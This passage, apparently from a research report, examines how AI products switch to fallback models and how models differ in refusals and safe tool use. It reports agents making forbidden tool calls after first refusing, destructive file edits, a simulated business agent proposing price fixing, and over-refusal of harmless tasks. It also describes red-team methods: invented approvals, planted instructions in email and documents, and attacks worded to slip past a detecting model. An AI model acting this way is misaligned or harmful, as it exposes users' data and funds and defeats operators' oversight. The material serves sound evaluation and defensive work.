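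OpenAI has since designed a different process for GPT-5.6. According to its help page, a flagged request waits while an automated check runs. If the answer is safe to show, the same model continues. Otherwise the user sees a message that the content cannot be shown. While waiting, the user may choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, and OpenAI says that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". The promise covers only this control and not, for instance, what happens when an allowance runs out. Still, a false alarm now causes a delay instead of an unannounced change of model.

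OpenAI does not switch models for flagged API traffic either. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits on access to a model while the company reviews suspicious activity. The operator then knows which model did the work, but the agent may stop halfway through a task. For example, it might issue a refund and stop before recording it, and someone would then have to correct the records.

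### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, with visible fallbacks for cybersecurity and biology but hidden safeguards for work on frontier language models. Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguards in a system card of more than 300 pages, and readers soon found the disclosure. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which said that these safeguards would not be visible to the user. Anthropic would make Claude less effective at requests about, for example, the software for training a large model.

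The system card stated that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model" and named three methods for weakening Fable 5 itself, although some secondary reports describe this as a secret switch to a weaker model. One method was to change the prompt before it reached the model. Another used steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in some direction. The third was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, in which developers train a small set of weights to adjust a large model.

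So this was not an ordinary substitution, although fine-tuning comes close to one because it changes some of the weights that produce the answer. The consequence for a safety guarantee is much the same, since an operator who had tested Fable 5 would have been running an altered version of it on some requests. Zvi's newsletter review of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic as expecting the limits to have little effect on behavior apart from making the model less useful for this kind of work. That may have been right, but users could not check it. A label identifying the model would not have helped them, because it would have correctly named Fable 5.

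Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, the hidden limits would have applied to roughly 30% or more of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Companies that build AI models probably send more traffic than average, which would lower the share, but it would still be far higher than 0.03%.

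Anthropic reversed the policy within two days, after fierce criticism from researchers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statements, in which it apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity or biology already did, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic rewrote the relevant part of the system card on June 11 and recorded the change in its changelog, so the current text describes only the visible fallback.

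### The argument over hidden safeguards

Anthropic hid the limits partly to hinder attackers and partly to save time. An attacker who sees a refusal knows the attempt has failed and can keep rewording the request until something gets through. A visible filter therefore has to withstand many attempts, and building one that can takes a while. The company argued that a hidden safeguard would be probed less, so it could target a narrower set of requests, which would mean fewer false alarms and an earlier release.

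This argument is stronger than the angriest replies acknowledged. Some critics also accepted the aim behind it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says Anthropic had fully legitimate reasons for not wanting others to build frontier models with Fable, and that its mistake was the secrecy.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim about false alarms. A user whose request Anthropic wrongly flagged would have received a weaker answer and had no reason to report it. In the Codex case, users could find GPT-5.2 in their logs, complain, and give OpenAI examples for tuning its classifier. A hidden limit removes that source of correction, so an error in the filter could last much longer. Few users were likely to complain whether or not the filter was accurate, so a low number of complaints would not show that false alarms were rare.

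The damage could also be greater for an agent than for a person reading a single answer. A person may notice a poor suggestion and ignore it, but an agent that gets one at step 12 builds on it in later steps, and the operator may spend days looking for a fault in the harness. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* raises a broader objection about trust. Its author, who builds models professionally, could no longer rely on Fable for that work and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible downgrade, as it did in other fields. The author welcomed the reversal but said it did not fully restore trust.

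Anthropic's next step weakens the case for secrecy. It now charges for requests in three categories, including frontier model development, when its filters decline them before any output. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the filters, and it makes probing more expensive while leaving the refusal visible. Anthropic also says that, as of September 2026, these are the categories in which it measures few false positives. If so, a visible filter for frontier development became fairly precise within about three months, and secrecy would mainly have allowed an earlier launch. The drawback is that users also pay when a filter wrongly declines a harmless request.

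### The missing safety measurements

People in these cases complained about slow answers, poor answers and broken trust. The cases are evidence of how models are switched and who finds out. They do not show that any switch made an agent more dangerous, because none of the accounts measures whether the replacement model refused fewer harmful requests or used its tools less carefully.

The closest thing to a safety measurement is a small audit in the Fable 5 system card. Anthropic's main tests of the model's behavior used Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's extra filters or fallback. For this audit, Anthropic turned on the filters and kept the usual fallback. A version of Opus 4.8 trained to help with even harmful requests played a malicious user. It conducted about 440 investigations of each model, with at most 50 actions in each, and scored the results itself.

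Fable 5 appeared harder to misuse than Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6, both of which also ran behind Anthropic's filters. In more than half of the transcripts, requests to Fable fell back to Opus 4.8. This is encouraging evidence about misuse of a product that switches models, but the scores cover Fable 5, its filters and Opus 4.8 together, and Anthropic does not report separate scores for what happened after a switch. The result could come from Fable's own refusals, from flagged requests having to get past two sets of filters, or from Opus 4.8 being more cautious when it took over a suspicious conversation than when it handled one from the start.

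The audit also focused on people trying to misuse the model, so it provides little evidence about an agent that issues a careless refund or obeys an instruction planted in an email. The company Andon Labs ran a test closer to that kind of work, in which Fable 5 managed a simulated vending-machine business and sometimes behaved badly, such as by proposing to fix prices with competitors. The test never triggered a fallback, so its results apply only to the underlying model.

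## How far models differ in refusing requests and holding back from tool use

Researchers who run several models on the same cases can measure how much the models differ without the history effect. Two models can be three percentage points apart in how often they take a forbidden action, or nearly forty, and models that seem similar in conversation can behave very differently once they have tools.

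### Refusals that later give way

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in 35 simulated work settings with tools, permissions and written policies. In many of the harmful cases, a separate language model played a user who wanted something the policies forbade. The user might ask for a permitted summary of a confidential finance report, then ask the agent to send the report to an outside consultant, claiming that management had approved it. The simulated user read each reply before writing again, so it could respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request or inventing an approval. Other attacks came through documents, tool results or stored memories. Runs averaged 14.7 turns.

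Asif and colleagues scored the agent's actions rather than its written replies. They counted a run as unsafe if the agent shared the file, even if its reply was cautious, but not if it only claimed to have shared the file. When they scored only the final reply, they missed 22% of the unsafe runs. They also ran harmless tasks to measure over-refusal. Seven of the 13 models cover most of the range.

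| Model | Refused at first | Refusals that later gave way | Unsafe runs overall | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 8% | 4% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 27% | 22% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 47% | 41% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 60% | 58% | 33% |

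Suppose the shop ran its refund agent on Opus 4.6 and kept Haiku 4.5 as a cheap fallback. Opus initially refused in 76% of the adversarial runs, but later took the forbidden action after 8% of those refusals. Haiku initially refused in only 36% of the runs, and later took the forbidden action after 47% of its refusals. Haiku also refused more of the harmless tasks, 30% against 17% for Opus.

Whether an agent keeps to a refusal matters more in a long task because it has more chances to reverse it. The customer can write again, or a forwarded message can repeat the request in different words. Many refusal tests stop at the first answer, so an agent that refuses at step 5 and makes the forbidden call at step 25 would pass. In 17% of Haiku's adversarial runs, the model refused first and took the forbidden action later. Those runs make up about two-fifths of its unsafe runs.

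Short tests also understate the difference between models. When Asif and colleagues allowed only one turn, Haiku acted unsafely in 12% of runs and Opus in none. The rates rose to 33% and 2% after eight turns, and to 41% and 4% over the full conversation, so a single-turn comparison would have shown about a third of the full gap. The gap was also smaller with a fixed script, in which the simulated user could not see the agent's replies. Haiku's unsafe rate was then 25% and Opus's was 1%.

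More failures appeared when Asif and colleagues ran each combination of scenario and attack up to ten times. Haiku took the forbidden action at least once in 75% of combinations, compared with 18% for Opus. An attacker who can keep opening new conversations with the agent can expect success rates closer to these than to the single-run rates.

The smallest figures need some caution because the results on refusals conflict with the overall results. The former say that 6% of Opus's adversarial runs began with a refusal and ended unsafely, but the latter put all of its unsafe runs at 4%. Runs that turn unsafe after a refusal are a subset of all unsafe runs, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of runs. The figures for the three GPT-5.6 models conflict in the same way. These discrepancies are far too small to explain the gap between Opus and Haiku, but they make the order of the best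 few models doubtful.

### From refusing in chat to refraining from a tool call

Operators often have little besides refusal scores for a possible fallback model, so it matters whether those scores predict how the model uses tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions. The first was a plain chat message, and the second was a message to a model with tools. The third also went to a model with tools, but added the kind of pressure used in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). A program then checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as filling in an order's approval field with text that bypasses approval.

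Gupta and colleagues ran 384 harmful requests in all three versions on each of five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Their main measure is the share of the requests a model refused in chat for which it made a forbidden tool call once it had tools.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call after a chat refusal | The same, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
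| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of harmful requests in chat. But with tools and no added pressure, Qwen made a forbidden call for 52% of the requests it had refused, and Llama did so for 23%. An operator who chose a fallback by matching chat refusal rates would have considered the two models interchangeable.

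A small gap is not always a good sign, and Command R's low score is partly the result of how seldom it used tools. It made a tool call for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also used tools for just 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. The small phone agents in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* similarly seldom took any useful action.

The safety instructions in a system prompt stay in place after a switch, but they may not work as well on the new model. Gupta and colleagues compared a neutral system prompt with one that stated explicit safety rules. The rules cut Gemma's gap from 25% to 3% and Llama's from 37% to 11%, but Mistral's fell only from 25% to 23%. If the shop tested its instructions on Gemma and then switched to Mistral at step 12, it would lose most of their benefit.

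*Mind the GAP* (2026) reached the same basic result earlier. Cartagena and Teixeira gave each harmful request to a model once in plain chat and once with tools available, in several fields, and checked the tool calls against a fixed list of forbidden actions. Gupta and colleagues report that requests the models refused in chat often led to unsafe calls when the models had tools. They borrowed much of this design for their own study, but added the version with pressure and counted only requests that the model had refused in chat, so that a model that rarely refuses cannot distort the measure.

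Some of the gap probably comes from wording. The chat prompts do not mention tools, while the other versions ask for specific ones, so a model might be responding to the more businesslike phrasing as well as to the tools. False alarms explain little of the gap, since the rules for forbidden actions fired on at most 3.4% of harmless runs with tools. A more serious limitation is that the models are fairly small and ran in a minimal harness without planning or memory. The results show that chat refusals can be a poor guide to tool use, but they do not measure the gap for the models that companies now deploy as agents.

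Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a cause and identified a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In four of the five models the pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, usually by stopping the tool call altogether instead of producing a safer one. A safeguard built on such internal signals would need refitting for each fallback model and might work much less well on some than on others.

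### Safety at the start of a conversation

A model's score also depends on what came before the harmful request. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (Sun, Liu and Weng, 2026) introduces SODA, a benchmark that measures this with 400 harmful requests in 16 simulated settings, such as a bank account, an email inbox and a file system. Seven open-weight models received each request at eight points in a conversation, ranging from the start to after the agent had completed 20 ordinary tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent took, or meant to take, a harmful action.

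All seven models were least safe when the harmful request came first.

| Model | Safe with no earlier task | After 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 39% | 55% | 58% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24% | 46% | 53% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59% | 62% | 75% | 79% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 83% | 88% | 90% | 92% |

The difference between two models therefore depends on when the harmful request arrives. Gemma-4-26B and Llama-3.1-8B were 77 points apart at the start and 34 points apart after 20 tasks, so an operator who measured the difference at only one of these stages could badly misjudge it at the other.

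This seems to conflict with Asif and colleagues' finding that longer conversations lead to more unsafe actions. But their extra turns gave an adversary more attempts, while the extra turns in SODA contained only routine work, so conversation length alone does not determine how safely a model acts.

Sun and colleagues then replaced parts of the history to see which mattered. Compared with a history of blank turns, restoring only the user's ordinary requests raised safety by 17 points on average, and restoring only the agent's replies raised it by 8. Safety still improved with depth when they kept the requests and replaced the agent's replies with random text or short agreeable sentences, but tool use got worse. On API-Bank, a test of correct tool calls, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 84% to 66% after 20 tasks with agreeable filler replies, compared with a drop from 85% to 82% after 20 tasks it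 had actually completed.

A fallback model is in a somewhat similar position because it inherits replies it did not write. The experiment gives some reason to hope that a history of routine requests would still make the fallback model safer, and some reason to worry about its tool calls. The analogy is loose because Sun and colleagues inserted meaningless or empty replies, whereas a fallback model usually inherits competent work by another model.

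A harness might instead discard the history when it switches to a fallback model, because that model can read less text at once or because the operator wants to remove whatever triggered a safety filter. Sun and colleagues never switched models, so what follows is an inference. Such a fallback would start at depth zero, where every model they tested was least safe. If Llama-3.3-70B took over after five ordinary tasks and lost the history, its rate of safe behavior would be nearer 24% than 53%. Tests that present each threat in a new conversation, as most benchmarks do, would then measure the fallback's safety more accurately than tests in long sessions, which would overstate it.

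Emptying the history could also make the fallback model safer by removing planted instructions or a user's earlier attempts at persuasion. But it could also delete the system's only record that the user had already asked for something forbidden. SODA cannot show which effect is larger, because all of its histories were harmless.

SODA also measures depth in completed tasks, not model calls. If the refund agent spends all 30 steps on one complaint, it is still at depth zero at step 12. Sun and colleagues did not test whether 11 steps of unfinished work help in the same way as several finished tasks.

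As a remedy, they recommend having an agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before it faces real users, and keeping those tasks in the conversation. A safety instruction in the system prompt raised safety at every depth but did not close the gap. In principle, an operator could save a warm-up for the fallback model too. The fallback model should probably write it itself, given how filler replies affected tool use.

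### Pairs that companies have deployed

None of these experiments chose its models because a company had paired them. The main evidence on models that companies have paired is in system cards, the reports on capability and safety that developers publish with a new model.

Fable 5 launched with Opus 4.8 as its fallback, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the two are close. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5, and describes its vulnerability to malicious attacks in agent work as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. On coding and computer-use safety tests, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview. The most likely exception is prompt injection, where Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A switch to Opus 4.8 therefore probably hands the task to a model that is at least somewhat easier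 to mislead with planted instructions, just after a filter has found something suspicious in the agent's material.

Outside testers had trouble telling Fable 5's work from Opus 4.8's. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts, and the program recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done a task. A published score for "Fable 5" in Claude Code may therefore partly reflect answers from Opus 4.8.

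The February 2026 switches from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 are harder to judge because more than one model has GPT-5.2 in its name, including GPT-5.2-Thinking, the general reasoning model, and GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for coding agents. The name in the log that revealed the switching was just GPT-5.2. On cybersecurity requests, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rates GPT-5.3-Codex as slightly less compliant with OpenAI's safety policy than GPT-5.2-Thinking but more compliant than GPT-5.2-Codex. It also describes GPT-5.3-Codex as more helpful than GPT-5.2-Thinking with legitimate security work. If the fallback was GPT-5.2-Thinking, it probably refused both prohibited and legitimate security requests slightly more often.

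OpenAI asked the same models multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could matter in making a biological weapon. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 30% for GPT-5.2-Thinking and 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Switching from GPT-5.3-Codex to "GPT-5.2" could therefore more than triple the rate on these questions or nearly eliminate it, depending on the version. The differences were smaller on OpenAI's other tests, where the rate stayed below 4% for every model.

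Restraint with tools may have changed in the opposite direction. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as reverting files, when they came across edits the user had made during a task. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. OwnYourAI, a company that reposted results from the system card, lists scores on a test of avoiding destructive actions of 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex and 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex, which means the older model failed twice as often. The list has no score for the general GPT-5.2. If that model did no better than its coding version, the switch made the agent considerably more likely to take destructive actions on users' files, although it became a little stricter about hacking requests.

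That would have made things worse for developers whom OpenAI flagged by mistake. When OpenAI tested its cybersecurity monitor on deliberately difficult examples, only 37% of the user prompts it flagged were truly high-risk, though the figure for live traffic may be quite different. When the fallback model was doing ordinary programming, its handling of files mattered more than its willingness to refuse. OpenAI's system card contains no prompt-injection test, so it doesn't compare the two models' resistance to such attacks.

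Newer Claude pairs also look broadly similar. Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, and Anthropic reports in the Opus 5 system card that the two behave similarly in long conversations about harmful topics. Opus 5 did better on questions about elections, but in some sensitive areas its answers were longer and more detailed than Anthropic wanted. Mythos 5.1, presumably the model underlying Fable 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests. According to Anthropic, it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at comparable rates. A fallback from Fable 5.1 to an Opus model might therefore make the agent a little more cautious in conversation but have little effect on its tool use.

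Anthropic also found that both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt. A developer who builds an agent on the API has to write such instructions, and without them, scores Anthropic measured with its own prompt would not apply.

Moving to a newer version can replace one kind of error with another. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity cases in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also declined more harmless ones. Between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, the share of acceptable answers in OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations rose from 59.7% to 89.6% for mental health but fell from 97.5% to 94.4% for self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) adds that the newer model resisted jailbreaks less well, which OpenAI considered acceptable because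 it did not intend the model for conversation. An operator who keeps an older model as a fallback therefore cannot assume that it is slightly worse in every respect.

*BLINDSPOT* has figures for both models in one newer OpenAI pair. If a Codex user retries a delayed GPT-5.6 Sol request with GPT-5.6 Luna, the unsafe rate in that benchmark rises from 2% to 5%, and over-refusal from 7% to 9%. The share of attack combinations that succeed at least once in ten runs rises from 11% to 19%. These differences are modest next to the one between Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, although both models are among those with inconsistent figures.

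### Can a benchmark pick the safest fallback?

The obvious way to choose a fallback model is to take the candidate with the lowest rate of harmful answers on a public benchmark. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied how well this works when the requests change. Their main data are published results for 44 models on 393 harmful chat requests in seven categories. They compared two ways of choosing a single model. An operator with perfect hindsight would pick whichever model turned out to do the least harm on the requests used for scoring. A real operator has to pick on some requests, commit to that model, and then face others. The selection cost is the price of not knowing the future:

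selection cost = harm rate of the model chosen in advance − harm rate of the best model in hindsight

where both rates refer to the same new requests. The cost can't be negative, because no candidate does less harm on those requests than the hindsight choice.

When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, the loss from choosing between two models averaged 0.3 percentage points. When they held back whole categories, so that the chosen model was tested on kinds of harm not used to choose it, the loss rose to 4.5 points. With all 44 models to choose from, it rose from 3 to 11 points. A random split puts similar requests in both parts, so a model that did well on the first will probably do well on the second. A model's record on other kinds of request is weaker evidence of how it will handle copyright requests, for example, and the ranking of models can change.

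An operator who reads only the leaderboard will also overestimate how safe a model is on new kinds of requests. The safest of the 44 models produced harmful output on 3.3% of all requests. When Bhatti and Vaddina chose a model using some categories of requests and tested it on the rest, the average rate was 11.3%. This difference matters particularly for fallbacks after a safety filter, because the filter tends to send the fallback model unusual material, which may well be less like the benchmark than the agent's ordinary work is.

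Using benchmarks to choose a model in advance still removed most of the harm, since a model picked at random from the 44 would have given harmful output on about 34% of requests. The added harm from choosing in advance is uncertain. With all 44 models, it drops from 11 points to about 1 if one of the two automated judges does all the scoring, though for pairs of models it remains between 3 and 4 points under either judge. The copyright requests account for much of the effect. Bhatti and Vaddina also examined six other sets of safety tests, and only three of the seven passed the statistical test they had set in advance. On HarmBench, one of the others, the added harm for pairs was just 0.2 points.

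Choosing a fallback model by harm alone ignores how often it refuses harmless requests. The lowest-harm model of the 44 refused such requests at 1.62 times the median rate. As a fallback, it would stop a good deal of legitimate work, especially behind a filter with many false alarms. At the shop, more customers with valid claims would not receive their refunds.

Benchmarks can also give conflicting results for the same model. Llama-3.3-70B was among the best models in *BLINDSPOT*, with 7% unsafe runs and 97% of harmless tasks completed. In SODA it was the second least safe of seven models, behaving unsafely in 76% of cases at the start of a conversation and 38% after 20 tasks. The *BLINDSPOT* agents were given the relevant policies, which may explain part of the difference, but the tests differ in many other ways. An operator choosing a fallback for an agent with detailed written rules might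 reasonably give *BLINDSPOT* more weight, but would still want to know about the SODA result.

Large differences between models are more dependable than small ones. In *BLINDSPOT*, Asif and colleagues found Opus 4.6 far safer than Haiku 4.5 against all five groups of attacks and in every field they reported. A benchmark can be used to rule out a fallback like Haiku 4.5 for such work with some confidence, but it is much less useful for choosing between two models that score 4% and 5%.

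The choice of model may also matter less than the defenses around it. In one set of prompt-injection tests that Bhatti and Vaddina analyzed, the strongest defense cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 48% to 7%. They conclude that each model should be compared together with its defense. For an operator, this means checking that the fallback model runs behind the same defenses as the primary one before considering small differences in leaderboard scores.

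Bhatti and Vaddina also estimated how much the fallback model matters in a system that relies on the primary model to detect planted instructions. They simulated this system by combining records of separate runs. If the primary model mentioned a planted instruction, its own run counted. Otherwise, a fallback model did the task from the beginning. Several primary models almost never mentioned such instructions, so the fallback handled 94% to 98% of tasks, and the system mostly amounted to running the fallback model after an extra step.

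The study then simulated an attacker who words the planted text so that the primary model is less likely to remark on it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the fallback models, this attack lowered the estimated rate of harm by 4.9 to 10.6 points, because it sent more tasks to a model that resisted nearly all of the planted text. Without Sonnet, the same attack raised the estimated rate by 2.3 to 8.9 points. A test of how often the primary model notices an attack would have given the same result in both cases.

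This estimate comes from old records, not a live test. It assumes that the primary model makes its remark before it does anything harmful, and that the fallback model starts afresh instead of inheriting a half-finished task. Bhatti and Vaddina searched for published tests that switch models partway through a task during an attack and found none.

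## Experiments that switch models mid-task: performance and working habits

Three controlled studies from 2026 switched models in the middle of ordinary work, covering short conversations, coding tasks and long projects such as planning a group trip. Published tests may not yet switch models in the middle of an attack. The three studies measured how well the second model performed and which working habits it showed. None measured harm, so they bear on safety only indirectly. They did measure the history effect, which side-by-side tests cannot, and it was large for some pairs of models.

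### The switch matrix

Khraishi and colleagues tested all 81 ordered pairs of nine models, including each model paired with itself. Model A wrote every turn of a conversation except the last, and model B wrote the last one. They ran 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, a model answers ten questions about a passage, and the score is the word overlap between its last answer and a reference answer. In Multi-IF, a user makes three requests that add checkable instructions, such as a required keyword or a length limit. A conversation succeeds only if it satisfies every instruction.

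For a single conversation *e* with score *s*, the history effect is

δ(A→B, *e*) = *s*(A→B, *e*) − *s*(B→B, *e*)

Here B→B means B wrote every turn, and Δ(A→B) is the average difference over all conversations. Each difference compares two versions of the same conversation, so variation in difficulty between conversations has little effect.

On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano succeeded in 33.3% of conversations when it wrote all three turns. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the first two, the rate rose 13 points to 46.5%, the largest gain in the study. Sonnet also succeeded in 46.5% of conversations when it wrote all three turns, so giving the last turn to a much weaker model did not lower the success rate. Sonnet succeeded in 42.9% of conversations that GPT-5-nano had started, about 4 points below its own rate, but the difference was not statistically significant.

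Some of GPT-5-nano's gain comes from the scoring. Multi-IF counts the instructions from every turn, so GPT-5-nano got credit for whatever Sonnet did correctly in the first two turns. The published scores do not separate this credit from any improvement in GPT-5-nano's own turn.

CoQA avoids this problem because only the last answer counts toward the score. The passage also stays in the conversation, so the second model always has the information it needs. Its score still depended on which model had written the earlier answers. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the second model sometimes stayed consistent with those answers, for instance about which person a pronoun referred to, instead of going back to the passage.

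Effects on Multi-IF ranged from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 13, and effects on CoQA reached about 4 points in either direction. Of the 72 pairs of different models, 16 had a statistically significant effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, while chance alone would produce three or four on each. Nine of the 16 effects on CoQA and 16 of the 18 on Multi-IF were gains, so taking over another model's conversation is not harmful in general. But 13 of the 18 significant effects on Multi-IF involved just two receiving models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both scored poorly when working alone, so they had the most to gain from a partner's early turns.

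Reversing the order of two models can turn a loss into a gain. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 7.6 points on Multi-IF when it took over from GPT-5-nano, the largest loss in the study, but GPT-5-nano gained 9.6 points when it took over from Haiku. Testing only one direction would not have shown whether the other helped or hurt. Switching between models from the same family kept scores stable on only one benchmark. Switches among the three GPT-5 models barely changed CoQA scores, but GPT-5-nano gained 10.6 points on Multi-IF when it took over from GPT-5.2.

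Khraishi and colleagues then split each effect into parts:

Δ(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε_AB

Here μ is the average effect over all pairs. A's prefix influence, α_A, is how much A's history tends to help or hurt whichever model continues it. B's suffix susceptibility, β_B, is how much B tends to gain or lose by continuing another model's history. ε_AB is the part of the effect specific to the pair. On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano's susceptibility was +7.8 points and Sonnet 4.5's was −4.2.

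These two numbers per model explained most of the variation in switch effects, even for pairs left out of the fit. The split was less accurate for the worst pair, Haiku after GPT-5-nano, where it gives a loss of 4.6 points and the measured loss was 7.6.

Prefix influence also correlated more strongly across the two benchmarks (about 0.6) than susceptibility did (about 0.2). These figures are rough because only nine models were tested, but they suggest that operators shouldn't expect a fallback model that copes well with inherited history in one job to cope equally well in another.

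### The Handoff Tax

Most fallback models have to do much more than a single final turn. In the refund task, the fallback model takes over at step 12 and has 19 steps to run. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied such switches in coding agents, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with tests that check whether a fix works. The agents switched between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, or between GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

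The experiment switched each pair of models in both directions at seven points, ranging from the 5th to the 50th percentile of the number of steps the first model normally takes on tasks of similar difficulty. For Haiku on a task of medium difficulty, the switch came between steps 35 and 66. The experiment included 58,000 runs, counting those that used one model throughout.

The files that the first model had edited always stayed in place, but the history given to the second model varied. That model got either the full history, a summary by the first model, a summary it had written itself after reading the full history, or only a note that another agent had worked on the task. The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the seven switch points.

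| What the second model received | Haiku → Opus | Luna → Sol | Opus → Haiku | Sol → Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Summary by the outgoing model | 71.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% | 79.8% |
| Summary by the incoming model | 69.6% | 68.8% | 63.7% | 80.4% |
| No history | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| *No switch: weaker model alone* | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
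| *No switch: stronger model alone* | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |

The solo rates differ between directions because each comparison includes only tasks on which the first model was still working at the switch point.

To judge a switch, Ganz and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the two models it recovered:

recovery = (rate after the switch − weaker model's rate) / (stronger model's rate − weaker model's rate)

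Switching from Haiku to Opus with the full history closed 47% of the gap between their solve rates, and switching from Luna to Sol closed 36%. Opus's solve rate was 10 percentage points lower after Haiku than when it worked alone, and Sol's was 16 points lower after Luna. The weaker models gained from the reverse switch, with Haiku's solve rate rising 11 points after Opus and Luna's rising 17 points after Sol.

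Dropping the weaker model's history helped the stronger model. Compared with keeping the full history, it raised scores by 3.1 points for Opus (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points for Sol (9.2 to 15.4). This recovered about three-quarters of Sol's loss but only about a third of Opus's. The rest of the loss presumably came from the weaker model's edits, which were still in the files.

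Dropping the stronger model's history lowered the weaker model's score by 4.7 points for Haiku and 5.6 for Luna. Without that history, Haiku also took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch as it did with a summary from Opus, and Luna took twice as many as it did with one from Sol, probably because they had to rediscover what the stronger model had already worked out. Extra steps give an agent that can issue refunds or delete files more chances to do damage.

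The differences between the two kinds of summary were small and varied between the Claude and GPT pairs, so the experiment doesn't settle which model should write the summary. The timing of the switch made a clearer difference to the stronger models. Opus recovered 57% of the gap with the full history when it took over early and 39% when it took over late, and Sol's recovery fell from 44% to 30%.

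Ganz and colleagues tested whether Opus, the stronger model, would do better if it knew that the earlier work wasn't its own. When they added a message saying that a different model had done the work so far, the pass rate rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, less than it rose when they removed the history.

The "tax" in the title refers to money as well as quality. Switching from Haiku to Opus with the full history cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 for using Opus from the start. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus would have cost $0.90, including the cost of Haiku's work, and would have solved 79.2% of the tasks. A coding agent can restart this way because its edits can be undone, but the refund agent can't once the customer has the money.

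The poor results for switching to a stronger model may be specific to coding. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements bit by bit, switching from Haiku to Opus recovered 86% of the gap, and switching from Opus to Haiku recovered 31%. The model that takes over is the first to receive the complete request, so it helps if that model is the stronger one. On difficult web searches, switching from Luna to Sol recovered 96%. Ganz and colleagues ran each coding task only once per condition. They also switched only within a family, so their figures don't cover an outage that moves a task from one company's model to another's.

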